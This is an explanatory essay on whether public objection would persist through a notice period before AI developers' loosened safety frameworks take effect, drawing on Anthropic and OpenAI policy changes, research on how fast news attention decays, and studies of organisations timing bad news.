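# Whether public scrutiny outlasts a notice period before weakened AI safety policies take effect

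## What does a notice period ask of the people who would object?

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and what safeguards it will apply once a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. Developers write these policies themselves and can rewrite them, and some revisions have made them weaker. Some critics therefore want a notice period, which would require a developer to announce a weakening change some time before it takes effect so that outsiders could read it and object. Outsiders would not gain the power to block the change, so the notice period can only work if people object and are still objecting, or could easily start again, when the change takes effect.

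METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows the usual parts of a framework. For each kind of danger, the developer defines risk tiers by what a model can do and lists the safeguards each tier requires. One sample tier covers a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself at no more than the cost of hiring human experts. A model reaches this tier when it solves, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. Before building such a model, the developer must be able to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from most would-be thieves. Before releasing it, the developer must verify the identity of customers who want the hacking abilities. The developer could later weaken any of these terms, for example by raising eight hours to forty or by making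 the identity check a goal rather than a requirement.

A revision is a loosening if it removes or narrows such a commitment or makes it conditional. Anthropic clearly did this in February 2026. Until then, it had committed to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of others and puts its more ambitious measures into industry-wide recommendations, which it does not commit to following alone. Other cases are arguable. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research if AI tools were speeding the work up dramatically while overall progress stayed level or slowed. The company presents this as getting a difficult definition right, but a critic could call it a narrower trigger for the same safeguards.

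Someone has to decide which revisions a notice rule covers. If the developer decides, the rule will exempt whatever the developer thinks is small. Anthropic (2026) describes a May 2025 change to its security rules as a minor revision on its page of past versions, but at least one careful outside reader suspected it was a large one.

A notice period is the time between the announcement, when the developer makes a change public, and the effective date, when the new text begins to govern what the developer does. A comment period is a time when the developer invites written views on a proposed change, which suggests that the text can still change. A developer could give 60 days' notice of a finished text without inviting comment, and objectors would then have nobody in particular to write to and no promise of an answer.

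### What developers promise now

Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to publish each new version "prior to or on its effective date" and to record the differences in a change log. It could therefore publish a change on the day it takes effect, with no notice period. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management. Since April 2026 the Trust has had the power to approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers and to request external review of the company's Risk Reports, its regular published assessments of the danger from its models. The Trust's role in changes to the policy itself is still only advisory.

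The wording used to be a little stricter. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, lists among the new passages a promise to update the public text "before any changes take effect". The May 2025 version kept that promise. Version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, loosened it by adding the words "or on", and loosened much else. The practical loss was small, because the old promise set no minimum notice and an hour's warning would have met it.

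Version 3.0 itself came with no public notice. Anthropic (2026) announced it on 24 February, the day it took effect, so anyone who objected was objecting to a policy already in force. In a personal post the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of staff predicted that some people would be upset and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with its Preparedness Framework, to meet Californian and European Union rules on advanced AI. In it, OpenAI commits to publishing material changes, and its justification for them, within 30 days of the update. Outsiders could learn of a weakened policy a month after it took effect. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI's Irish company review material updates, so the people who see a change in time to object are insiders.

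Anthropic also does much of its explaining after the fact. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including revised thresholds. Many of the company's concrete targets are now in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public goals, not hard commitments. It archives goals on its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) page once it has completed or "meaningfully modified" them. Anthropic promises to report such modifications, but does not promise in the policy to announce them in advance.

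So far, no developer seems to have announced a looser safety framework and then waited a fixed time before applying it. The nearest case is Anthropic's October 2026 revision of its usage policy, which binds the people who use Claude, not the company. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that the new rules take effect on 12 November, about five weeks after the announcement. Most of the changes tightened the policy, but Yeniçağ's *Anthropic’ten radikal adım*, a Turkish newspaper report, mentions that Anthropic eased a general restriction on personalised voter targeting to make room for harmless information campaigns and translation.

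Protos, Yeniçağ and Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* all led with a new ban on cruelty toward Claude rather than the loosened policy. Three reports are a small sample, but they illustrate a limit of notice periods. A developer can publicly announce a loosening five weeks ahead, and the public can still spend those weeks on a stranger clause next to it.

### The argument over late changes

The idea of a comment period for safety frameworks came up in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025. On 23 May, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in his thread of short posts, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (Greenblatt, 2024), about a change Anthropic had made nine days earlier. The change narrowed the set of insiders that Anthropic's stricter security standard had to withstand. On 22 May, Anthropic had announced that it was applying that standard. Greenblatt objected partly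 to the substance of the change and partly to the sequence, writing that lowering the bar at the last minute is not how safety policies should work.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied on 26 May that he was unsure whether he disagreed but wanted to put the case against. He argued that a late change would be a bad sign if a developer had understood the risks long in advance, but that developers often have not. They may understand the risks better as the decision approaches, and what they learn may justify a lower bar. Because each company acts on its own judgement under voluntary policies, outsiders should expect some late weakening even from companies whose judgement is unbiased. He conceded that biased judgement would produce the same pattern, and that outsiders have trouble telling the two apart. He took this as a reason to want something better than voluntary policies, but not as a reason to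 treat companies as if the better system already existed. In his view, voluntary policies are less a commitment than a way to see how a company is currently weighing the trade-offs.

Greenblatt replied within twenty minutes. He argued that much of the point of these policies is that people can comment on them in advance and press for better ones, and that a last-minute change may leave the world no time to understand it and respond. He wanted a norm against substantially weakening a policy just as it comes into use. He thought a reasonable company might sometimes break the norm, but should expect some blame by default, and more if it gave no good explanation. Cotton-Barratt was fairly sympathetic, and then suggested that developers might specify a period for public comment before they implement a change. He added that even a short period could be of some value.

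Cotton-Barratt's argument is compatible with a notice period, because it shows that a late change can be correct but leaves open whether a correct change has to apply at once. If a company learns that a safeguard is pointless, a notice period means keeping the safeguard for a few more weeks, or holding back a model that can only be released under the new rule. Holding back a model may be a large disadvantage for a company racing its competitors, and most of the disagreement in practice would probably be about that. Only loosenings would be delayed, since a developer that wants to tighten its policy has no reason to wait. The delay would also help with the difficulty Cotton-Barratt raises, because outsiders can tell fair judgement from biased judgement only if they have the reasons and time to check them.

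### The work of objecting

People who would object to a change first have to notice it. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for its next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. The change log inside the policy mentions the decision, but *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that the summary on the company's web page of versions leaves it out. A reader of that page had to open a linked copy with the edits marked. Anthropic told the newsletter that it still defined the capability thresholds for the next level, but according to the article, the original promise had also covered detailed warning-sign tests. Between 24 February and 8 July 2026 Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into force, roughly one a month, and an outsider who wanted to catch every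 loosening would have had to compare each version with the last.

People who notice a change must then judge it, which takes expertise, and object publicly. Greenblatt remarked that such criticism takes a lot of time and has downsides for him, that he has never published some of his concerns about AI companies for that reason, and that the same is probably true of other people. If so, the public record already understates how much informed objection exists on the first day, and keeping an objection going for a month takes more of critics' already scarce time and effort.

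An objection doesn't strictly have to last the whole month, since sharp criticism on the second day could lead a board to withdraw the change on the third. But a developer that expects its critics to have moved on by the effective date has no need to withdraw anything. It can publish the change, say little, and wait. It has reason to reconsider if it expects that people will be ready to publish, organise, sue or resign at the end of the month, and not merely be aware of the change. How long the developer expects scrutiny to last therefore matters from the start.

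### Four courses scrutiny could take

Suppose a developer announces a loosening today and sets the effective date 30 days off.

Scrutiny may fade during the notice period. If attention halves every seven days, about 5 per cent of the first day's level is left after 30 days (2^(−30/7)). If it halves every 30 days, half is left. These half-lives are only illustrations, but with either one, a longer notice period leaves fewer people paying attention when it ends, which is a problem for the proposal. If this happens, most articles and posts should appear in the first few days, the effective date should get little comment, and people who objected on the first day should still disagree when asked.

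Scrutiny may also fade and then return on the effective date, perhaps at a lower peak, because the date gives reporters a reason to write and critics a reason to repeat themselves. The length of notice would then hardly matter, provided somebody kept track of the date. But the effective date of a safety framework may pass unnoticed. Users may run into a new usage rule when it takes effect, but nothing visible happens on the day a safety framework changes, and the first sign may be a model release weeks later. Greenblatt's post appeared a day after Anthropic announced its new protections and nine days after the policy had changed, which suggests that the product news prompted the criticism more than the policy date did.

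Objection could instead build during the notice period, since the more forceful kinds take time to arrange. A joint letter needs signatories, a lawsuit needs a lawyer and a plaintiff, and employees need to find out who else is worried. In that case, later objections would be fewer but take more effort, and would come more from organisations and groups than from lone commentators. Public interest might be falling meanwhile, so page views would be a misleading measure of scrutiny. A longer notice period would then help the critics, at least until they ran out of people or money.

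The last possibility is that scrutiny falls because the developer has persuaded its critics. Cotton-Barratt's argument implies that this should sometimes happen, since a month is long enough to share better information if that is the reason for the change. Critics can also partly accept a change on their own. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judged it better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company will not follow, though it worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

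The number of objections falls whether critics are persuaded or just lose interest. Researchers can tell which happened by asking critics again and checking whether the developer gave new reasons or amended the text. A later incident would also help, because it should revive objections that people had merely stopped raising, but not ones they had been persuaded to give up.

Different groups may follow different courses. Newspapers could lose interest within days while a campaign group is still collecting signatures. Employees may hear of a change before the public does and have jobs to lose, so they could respond differently from both. Since no developer seems to have tried a notice period on a safety framework, the evidence for any of the four courses has to come indirectly, from how attention to other news changes over time, from public consultations, and from companies in other industries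 that announced unpopular changes ahead of time.

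## How fast does public attention to a news event fade?

Researchers have studied simple fading more than the other three courses that scrutiny could take during a notice period. Political scientists first studied it in large public problems such as poverty and pollution, which hold people's interest for months or years. Since the 2000s, other researchers have used website logs to count a single story's readers by the day or minute. A notice period of 30 or 90 days falls between those timescales, so an estimate of how much interest would remain at the end has to use both kinds of research.

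### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Americans had recently become alarmed about pollution when Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, asked how long the alarm would last. He thought that public interest in a domestic problem says little about whether the problem is getting better or worse. Interest follows what he called the issue-attention cycle, whose five stages vary in length but, in his view, almost always come in the same order:

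1. In the pre-problem stage the problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups worry about it.
2. Next comes alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. A dramatic series of events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, makes the public notice. People are alarmed, and also confident that society can fix the problem soon.
3. People then realise the cost of significant progress. A solution would take a lot of money and large sacrifices, and many of the people who want it also benefit from the cause. Cars produce smog, but millions of people want to keep driving.
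4. Intense public interest gradually declines.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs explained the decline in attention by how people react to learning what solving the problem would take. Some get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about it, and some get bored, though most feel a mixture. By then another issue has usually begun to alarm the public, and its novelty draws people away. All of this could happen on a smaller scale during a notice period. Critics who get no answer in the first week have reason to feel discouraged, and a month rarely passes without newer AI news.

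Downs thought only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle. These problems generally hurt a minority much more than the majority, and the arrangements that cause the harm benefit most people or a powerful few. They are also unexciting, or have stopped being exciting. Public interest in the problems behind the urban riots of the 1960s, for example, dropped sharply once television stopped showing riots every night. A loosened safety framework fits this description fairly well. Few people, if any, can point to a harm on the day a developer weakens a test, and the developer and its customers may both gain from a faster release. Changing a threshold also produces no dramatic events for television to show.

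Downs claimed that even after public attention to a problem has declined, the problem almost always gets more attention, effort and concern on average than problems the public has yet to discover. One reason is that organisations set up during the alarm usually outlive it. Another is that an old problem can recapture interest or become attached to whatever problem is dominant later. If he was right, a second loosening of a safety policy should meet a more attentive public than the first one did. But he supported the claim with examples, mainly from the American War on Poverty, and did not measure it. He also compared these problems with undiscovered ones, so his claim doesn't show how much of the peak attention remains.

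Political scientists have since found that issues can skip a stage or return to an earlier one, and that some never go through the cycle at all. The blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), which reprints much of Downs's essay, notes that economic conditions are a perennial concern in Gallup's polls on the country's most important problems, while most other concerns rise and fall. Accounts of such cycles have also tended to give little detail on what drives them, whether lobbying, competition from other issues or journalists' need for a story. Downs's stages describe national problems over years, whereas the loosening of an AI safety policy is one event within such a problem. His reasons for the decline in attention are more useful here because they could apply to a single announcement.

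### Counting readers by the minute and by the day

The fastest fading comes from digg.com, a website where users submitted news stories and voted for the ones they liked. A story that gathered enough votes quickly moved to the front page. Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, analysed the behaviour of a million users and tracked the votes on 1,110 front-page stories minute by minute for a day. In their model, the number of votes N grows each minute by a random proportion X, because people who know a story tell others. A novelty factor r, which starts at 1 and shrinks, reduces this growth:

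N_t = (1 + r_t X_t) N_(t−1)

Wu and Huberman estimated r from the votes and found that it had fallen below 0.03 after three hours. A stretched exponential, e^(−0.4t^0.4) with t in minutes, fitted it best. This curve falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential and faster than a power law. They put the half-life of novelty at 69 minutes, meaning the time in which a story uses up half of all the novelty it will ever have. The novelty factor itself halves within about a quarter of an hour.

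These numbers partly reflect how the website worked. A story usually stayed on the front page for one to two hours before newer ones replaced it, and users were unlikely to vote for stories they no longer saw. Wu and Huberman expected attention to fade at different speeds in different media. Judging by their result, almost everyone who will ever react to a single post about a policy change in a busy feed has probably done so by the next day.

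Interest in an encyclopaedia article lasts longer. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, studied views of Wikipedia articles about air crashes, 206 in English and 80 in Spanish. They adjusted for Wikipedia's overall traffic and followed each article for 50 days after its first peak. They then fitted three joined straight lines to each series on a logarithmic scale, where a straight downward line means an article loses the same share of its readers every day. The steep first line usually ended between three and ten days after the peak. On average, the fit explained 84 per cent of the variation in the English series and 80 per cent in the Spanish.

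The half-lives for individual crashes in this first phase ranged from 0.3 days to 24 in English and to 30 in Spanish. These figures are the inverse of the line's slope, which is not quite the time in which views halve. The number of deaths did not significantly affect how fast readers left, but above about 40 deaths, the peak in English-language views rose with the death toll. A crash involving a North American airline also drew roughly 50 times as many views as an equally deadly one involving an African airline. If the same holds for policy changes, a more shocking loosening would start with a larger audience and lose it at the usual rate, so more readers would remain a month later, and a developer would notice that.

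García-Gavilanes and colleagues looked at only one kind of event. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, compared earthquakes, deaths of notable people, aviation accidents, mass murders and terrorist attacks between July 2015 and June 2020. They used daily views of English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after each event and kept 8,921 events, nearly all of them deaths. They assumed that readers belong to two groups. Temporary-interest readers leave quickly, in an exponential decay. Long-interest readers leave slowly, in a power law. The views t days after the peak, as a share of the peak, are then:

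S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

C₁ and C₂ set the sizes of the two groups. At the typical β of around 0.4, the temporary group shrinks by a third every day. With α around 0.3, the long-interest group shrinks by about a fifth each time the number of days doubles, so it loses the same share between days 40 and 80 as between days 10 and 20. Igarashi and colleagues defined the switching point as the day when the long-interest group first outnumbers the temporary group. The median switching point was 10 or 11 days for every kind of event, close to the end of the steep phase that García-Gavilanes and colleagues had found for air crashes.

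The agreement on the first ten days is better than the agreement on what follows. Igarashi and colleagues also tried three older formulas on the same data, and their own beat these by only a small margin on most kinds of event. On deaths and mass murders a different formula did slightly better. It came from West and colleagues (2021), in *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, who averaged 2,362 series of daily mentions of public figures over the 400 days after their deaths. They added a burst that decays as a power law to a constant floor:

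S(t) = at^(−b) + c

After a person's death, the burst of mentions faded with an exponent b of 1.34 in the news and 1.54 on Twitter. After 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter, the burst was smaller than the ordinary level of interest the person had built up in life. By day 31 in the news and day 36 on Twitter, it made up only a quarter of all mentions, and that ordinary interest made up the rest.

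### Forgetting over years

Specialists forget technical documents far more slowly than the public forgets a crash. Candia and Uzzi (2020), in *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity*, studied citations to American patents granted from 1976 to 1995 and to physics papers published from 1950 to 1999. They also had two speeds in their model, though both phases decay exponentially and the unit of time is the year. Attention begins in communicative memory, which depends on people talking about a work. Each year some of it disappears at a rate p, and some moves at a rate r into cultural memory, which consists of records that people can look up. Cultural memory fades at its own, usually slower, rate q. Total attention t years after the start, from an initial amount N, is the sum of two parts:

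- from conversation, Ne^(−(p+r)t)
- from records, N × r/(p+r−q) × (e^(−qt) − e^(−(p+r)t))

Works in conversation are either forgotten, at rate p, or enter the records, at rate r, and recorded works are forgotten at rate q. The share of works that reaches the records is therefore r/(p+r), which would be one in eight if p were seven times r. Candia and Uzzi combined the three rates into an overall forgetting rate, q(p+r)/(q+r), which is one divided by the average time a work keeps any attention.

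This overall rate rose among both inventors and physicists as the amount of published work grew. Both groups also seem to have become more selective about what they keep on record, which slowed the rise. Citations over several decades are weak evidence that public attention to news is getting shorter, and the two studies of Wikipedia show no sign of it. The slow phase began at 10 or 11 days in the later study and at 3 to 10 days in the earlier one, though the difference may come from their methods.

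The most important part of the model for a notice period is r, the rate at which people turn talk into records. Arguing about a loosened policy on social media adds to the talk, while publishing a careful comparison of the old and new texts creates a record that a reporter can find on the effective date.

### What would be left after 30 and 90 days

How much attention remains after a few months depends heavily on the slow phase of the decline. Suppose, with invented values, that attention to a weakened policy had no slow phase and halved every three days. After 30 days it would have halved ten times, leaving about 0.1 per cent of the peak (2^(−10)). After 90 days it would have halved 30 times, leaving less than a billionth, so if a million people read about the change on the first day, nobody would still be reading about it.

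Suppose that the same decay turns into a power law with an exponent of 1 on day 10, when 9.9 per cent of the attention is left (2^(−10/3)). Attention is then inversely proportional to the time since the event, so day 30 has a third of the day-10 level, or 3.3 per cent, and day 90 has a ninth, or 1.1 per cent. The two cases are identical for the first ten days, but by day 90 the power law leaves about ten million times as many readers as the exponential decay.

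The fitted values of Igarashi and colleagues allow the same calculation for real events, with one added assumption, that the fast group of readers starts at the full height of the peak. For earthquakes β is 0.39, so on day 10 the fast group has shrunk to 2.0 per cent of the peak (e^(−3.9)). Day 10 is also the switching point, where the two groups are the same size, so the slow group is at 2.0 per cent as well. With α at 0.48, the slow group falls to 1.2 per cent on day 30 and 0.7 per cent on day 90. The fast group has practically vanished by then. The same steps give the last two columns for the other kinds of event:

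| Kind of event | Events | β | α | Switching point | Left on day 30 | Left on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 34 | 0.39 | 0.48 | day 10 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Deaths of notable people | 8,684 | 0.42 | 0.22 | day 11 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Aviation accidents | 43 | 0.45 | 0.31 | day 10 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Mass murders | 37 | 0.41 | 0.30 | day 11 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Terrorist attacks | 123 | 0.43 | 0.33 | day 11 | 0.6% | 0.4% |

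These estimates are rough because each parameter is a median over many events, and a set of medians need not describe any single event. It is still fairly clear that around 99 per cent of peak attention is gone within a month, and most of that loss comes in the first week. Even a short notice period would not avoid the loss, since by the earthquake values only about 9 per cent of the peak is left on day 7. Extending notice from 30 days to 90 would lose between a fifth and two-fifths of the few readers who remain. On these estimates, critics who ask for more time to organise give up little public attention.

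The fitted formula for mentions of public figures implies that mentions level off at a floor of roughly 3 per cent of the first day's total in the news and 1 per cent on Twitter. Including the floor, 3.9 per cent of first-day news mentions are left on day 30 and 3.1 per cent on day 90. But the floor comes from the person's fame, and an obscure clause in a safety framework has none. Without the floor, news mentions fall to 1.0 per cent on day 30 and 0.2 per cent on day 90, and Twitter mentions to 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. In that case, if the notice period were lengthened from 30 days to 90, less than a quarter of the attention left on day 30 would remain at the end.

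Whether public interest outlasts a long notice period depends on who the late readers are. If they still care about the event, most of them will still be reading when the period ends, but if they are only the background traffic that any article gets, real interest may have faded much earlier. Igarashi and colleagues suspected that background traffic explains the slow phase for deaths of notable people, where that phase is closest to flat. They thought that earthquakes might show real and lasting interest because they do so much damage. They called this idea largely speculative. A loosened safety policy has done no damage by day 30, so it is more like a death than an earthquake, or perhaps like neither.

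### Whether a date can bring readers back

All of these curves describe periods without new developments, and interest can return when something new happens. García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that their model fitted badly when a second shock, such as the discovery of the aircraft's black box, came soon after the crash.

Interest can also return on an anniversary without any new facts. Igarashi and colleagues stopped counting views at 300 days because they had noticed that views rose again about 365 days after an event, as happened with the article on the actor Alan Rickman a year after his death. They attributed the rise to people recalling the event on its anniversary, but left its size and frequency for later research. Candia and Uzzi also mention earlier work in which old events on Wikipedia attracted more edits and views around anniversaries and when a similar event occurred.

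This is mildly encouraging for a notice period, because it suggests that scrutiny could fade and then return on the effective date. But anniversaries are familiar occasions, and newspapers and Wikipedia's front page remind readers of them. Somebody would have to do the same for an effective date. Readers must also have heard of the event already. Many people knew who Alan Rickman was, but most people can't be reminded of a policy loosening that few noticed when the developer announced it.

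Unlike an anniversary, an effective date brings a change in policy. If the developer also releases a model that the old rule would have held back, the date comes with a new fact, which makes it more like the black box than the anniversary. The curves' estimate of about 1 per cent of attention remaining at day 30 is therefore for a day without new developments, and attention on the effective date could be higher. Nobody seems to have measured how much higher.

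### Readers and objectors

Igarashi and colleagues cite a survey of why people use Wikipedia, in which 30 per cent of respondents pointed to media coverage and 13 per cent to current events. Page views therefore largely follow the news. Because a view takes only a click, it measures curiosity, not whether the reader could judge a policy change or would take the trouble to object to it.

A fall in page views can overstate or understate the loss of critics. Suppose 50,000 people look up a weakened safety policy on the first day, and 200 of them know enough to criticise it and are ready to do so. If only those 200 come back on day 30, views have fallen by 99.6 per cent but the developer faces as many mobilised critics as before. The critics may not even appear in the count, because someone who has read the new text and is drafting a letter about it has no need to look it up again. But the few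 readers left on day 30 could equally be students and idle browsers, with all 200 critics gone. Igarashi and colleagues can't settle this, because they did not follow individual readers and their two groups are an assumption that makes the total fit.

Public interest still matters to critics who keep following the issue. A newspaper is more likely to print an objection that its readers want to read, and a developer has more reason to answer one that its customers will see. The decay curves are a better estimate of the audience an objection would have on the effective date than of the number of people who would object.

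These curves may also not fit a policy change. Most people understand an earthquake or a plane crash at once, and the worst is usually over by the time they read about it. A weakened policy takes longer to judge, and any harm comes after the effective date, perhaps long after. Interest may therefore build late, as with Greenblatt's objection, which came nine days after Anthropic's change.

An event with that timing could not have entered the data of Igarashi and colleagues. They dropped any event whose views peaked five or more days after it happened, or never reached 1,000 a day, because they judged that it had not set off a significant public response. Of the 705 earthquakes, accidents, murders and attacks on their list, 237 passed. The curves therefore describe events that quickly drew a large audience. The loosening of a safety policy might never draw one, in which case there would be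 no peak for attention to fall from. Or it might draw a small audience of specialists who return to it for years, as physicists do with papers.

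## Do organisations release bad news when few people are watching?

Decay curves show attention as a share of its peak, and they take the peak as given. But a developer that loosens its safety policy picks the day of the announcement, so it may be able to lower the peak. Press officers have long believed that timing can reduce attention. Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, recall that David Gergen, a communications assistant to Ronald Reagan, recommended Friday at 4 p.m. for releasing news that should go unnoticed, a practice journalists call a news dump. An organisation can also wait for bigger news to take airtime and readers away from its own story, an effect economists call crowding out. The Russian government announced a higher retirement age on the opening day of the 2018 football World Cup, which Russia was hosting.

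Stories like these suggest that organisations time bad news on purpose and that the timing reduces attention, but either claim can be true without the other. A manager may save bad news for Friday and find that investors respond as they would on a Tuesday, while a regulator may publish on Fridays out of habit and lose readers. A badly timed announcement deprives critics of the same readers whether or not the timing was deliberate. The motive matters because a developer that times its news on purpose would probably keep doing so under a notice rule.

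### Earnings announcements

Companies listed on American stock exchanges report their profits every quarter, on dates they choose. Researchers therefore have many thousands of dated announcements, along with share prices that show how strongly investors reacted.

DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, studied 143,583 earnings announcements from January 1995 to June 2006, of which 8,166 came on a Friday. They reasoned that investors distracted by the weekend would respond less to the news at first and more later, once they caught up. To measure how good or bad the news was, they subtracted the median analyst forecast from the profit per share and divided by the share price. They sorted the announcements into 11 groups, from the worst surprises to the best.

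When announcements came on Monday to Thursday, shares in the two best groups gained 5.8 percentage points more than shares in the two worst groups between the day before the announcement and the day after. For Friday announcements the gap was 0.9 points smaller, so the initial reaction was about 16 per cent weaker. Prices then kept drifting in the direction of the news from the second to the 75th trading day, and they drifted about 70 per cent further after Friday announcements. Trading volume around Friday announcements was also 8 per cent lower.

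In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, investor distraction delays the price change without reducing its eventual size, so releasing bad news on a Friday helps a manager who wants a high share price now but not one who cares only about the long run. A developer waiting out a notice period resembles the first manager, since it needs to avoid strong objections only until the policy takes effect. *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements*, an earlier version of the paper, also reported that Friday announcements were 45 per cent more likely than others to be negative surprises, which is consistent with deliberate timing.

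The weaker reaction may not be caused by Friday itself, because companies that announce on Fridays may be ones whose news moves prices less on any day. DellaVigna and Pollet found that these companies were about 10 per cent smaller. They controlled for size, but acknowledged that nobody can fully control for differences between companies.

Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, tested this explanation on earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share issues. They first compared companies that had announced on at least one Friday with companies that never had, using only announcements made from Monday to Thursday. If Friday caused the weak reaction, investors should have reacted similarly to both groups on those days, but they reacted less to the Friday companies on all four. When the researchers then compared the Friday companies'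 Friday news with the same companies' news on other days, the Friday reaction was no longer weaker. Vedrashko (2016), in a post with the same title, likens including companies that never announce on Fridays to including women in a study of prostate cancer rates.

Michaely and colleagues concluded that investors pay no less attention on Fridays, but that may not hold for earnings announcements. Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, say the American Friday effect disappears after the correction except for earnings announcements. They found no sign of Friday inattention in Australia, where companies must disclose important news as it arises and can't save it for a quarterly report.

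Share prices are also an indirect measure of attention, and most trading is done by computers, which aren't distracted by a coming weekend. deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock (2015), in *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements*, therefore measured what people did. They checked the timing of 120,165 quarterly announcements from 2000 to 2011 against at least two databases. They then counted news articles about each announcement, timed how quickly analysts revised their forecasts, and tracked Google searches for the company's ticker symbol and downloads of its filings from the US regulator's website. They compared each company mainly with itself at other times, which deals with much of the problem that Michaely and colleagues raised.

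Attention on Fridays was no lower than on other days, and downloads were higher. But attention did fall after the stock market closed and on days when many companies reported:

| Measure of attention | After trading hours | Busiest days, compared with slowest |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 7% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Speed of analysts' revisions | 7% slower | 4% slower |
| Downloads of filings | 19% fewer | 30% fewer |
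| Google searches | no change | 2% fewer |

Earnings news was worse on Fridays. The average announcement in the sample fell short of forecasts by 0.1 per cent of the share price, and Friday announcements fell short by a further 0.19 per cent. News was also worse after trading hours and on busy days, though by smaller margins. deHaan and colleagues suggest that managers who choose Fridays are wrong about when people pay attention, or have some other reason.

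A second paper by Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, split the week by hour as well as by day and found the worst earnings news on Friday evenings, a narrower pattern that looks more deliberate. Companies announcing then were less likely to hold a conference call, where analysts can ask questions. They were also relatively more likely to announce a major restructuring afterwards, and insiders traded shares in the direction of the news. Scheduling accidents can't easily explain all of this. A test that compares only days of the week could miss this kind of deliberate timing.

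### Short warning of an announcement

deHaan and colleagues also studied something closer to a notice period. Companies usually say ahead of time when they will report, and the average warning in 54,946 cases from 2006 to 2011 was 15.7 days. About a quarter of companies gave a week or less, and 3.4 per cent set the date on the day itself. Most had closed their books by the time they set the date, so managers probably knew roughly what the news would be.

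Companies with worse news gave shorter warning. After longer warnings, analysts revised their forecasts faster and people downloaded more filings, though the number of articles and searches did not clearly change. This modestly supports notice periods, since specialists responded to the extra time, but the wider public did not clearly do so. The parallel is imperfect because these companies announced only a date, while an AI developer under a notice rule would publish the new policy itself.

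Investors also learned from the choice of date. When a company scheduled its announcement for a Friday, its shares fell around the day it published the schedule, weeks before it released the figures. People who watch a developer's policies could likewise ask why it chose a public holiday as an effective date.

### Drug alerts

Doctors and patients have less time to follow news than investors, who lose money by missing it and often follow it for a living. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues a safety alert when it learns of a new side effect. *The Friday Effect* (Diestre, Barber and Santaló, 2020) found that people shared Friday alerts 34 per cent less on social media than alerts on other days. Friday alerts also got 23 to 66 per cent fewer news articles and were 12 to 51 per cent less likely to get any coverage. These drops in attention are much larger than those deHaan and colleagues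 found for earnings news on even the busiest days.

The study covered 441 alerts from 1999 to 2016, according to an article about it, *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly* (2022). Diestre and colleagues used reports of side effects to see whether people took a drug less after an alert. They estimate that moving the Friday alerts to other weekdays would cut side effects by 9 to 12 per cent and drug-related deaths by 22 to 36 per cent. Diestre thought it would be better to hold a Friday alert until the following week, because the extra attention would more than make up for the delay.

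Friday was the most common day for alerts, and drugs from companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49 to 56 per cent more likely to get a Friday alert. The evidence that this timing was deliberate is weaker than the evidence that it had an effect. The FDA sets the date, and companies that lobby may differ in other ways that influence when an alert is ready. The estimates of harm are uncertain for the same reason, since alerts about these companies' drugs might have drawn less coverage on any day.

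### Executive orders, attacks and disasters

Releasing bad news on a day with bigger news may hide it better than releasing it on a weekend. Djourelova and Durante looked for this tactic in American executive orders, which let a president direct the government without a vote in Congress. They collected 1,647 orders signed between 1979 and 2016 and measured daily news pressure, the airtime that evening newscasts gave to their three leading stories, excluding stories about the orders. A newscast has about 30 minutes, so longer leading stories leave less time for other news.

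On an average day a president had a 10 per cent chance of signing at least one order. When news pressure was five minutes higher the next day, the chance rose by 2.3 percentage points, or nearly a quarter. The rise occurred only when the opposing party controlled Congress and could be expected to attack the order. Djourelova and Durante found no effect for routine orders or for orders that the Associated Press did not report.

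The next day matters because coverage then is more negative and more often includes reactions from Congress, while coverage on the day of signing more often features the president's own statements. Coverage of a developer's policy change might follow a similar pattern, with the company's explanation on the first day and critics' reading of the text on the second.

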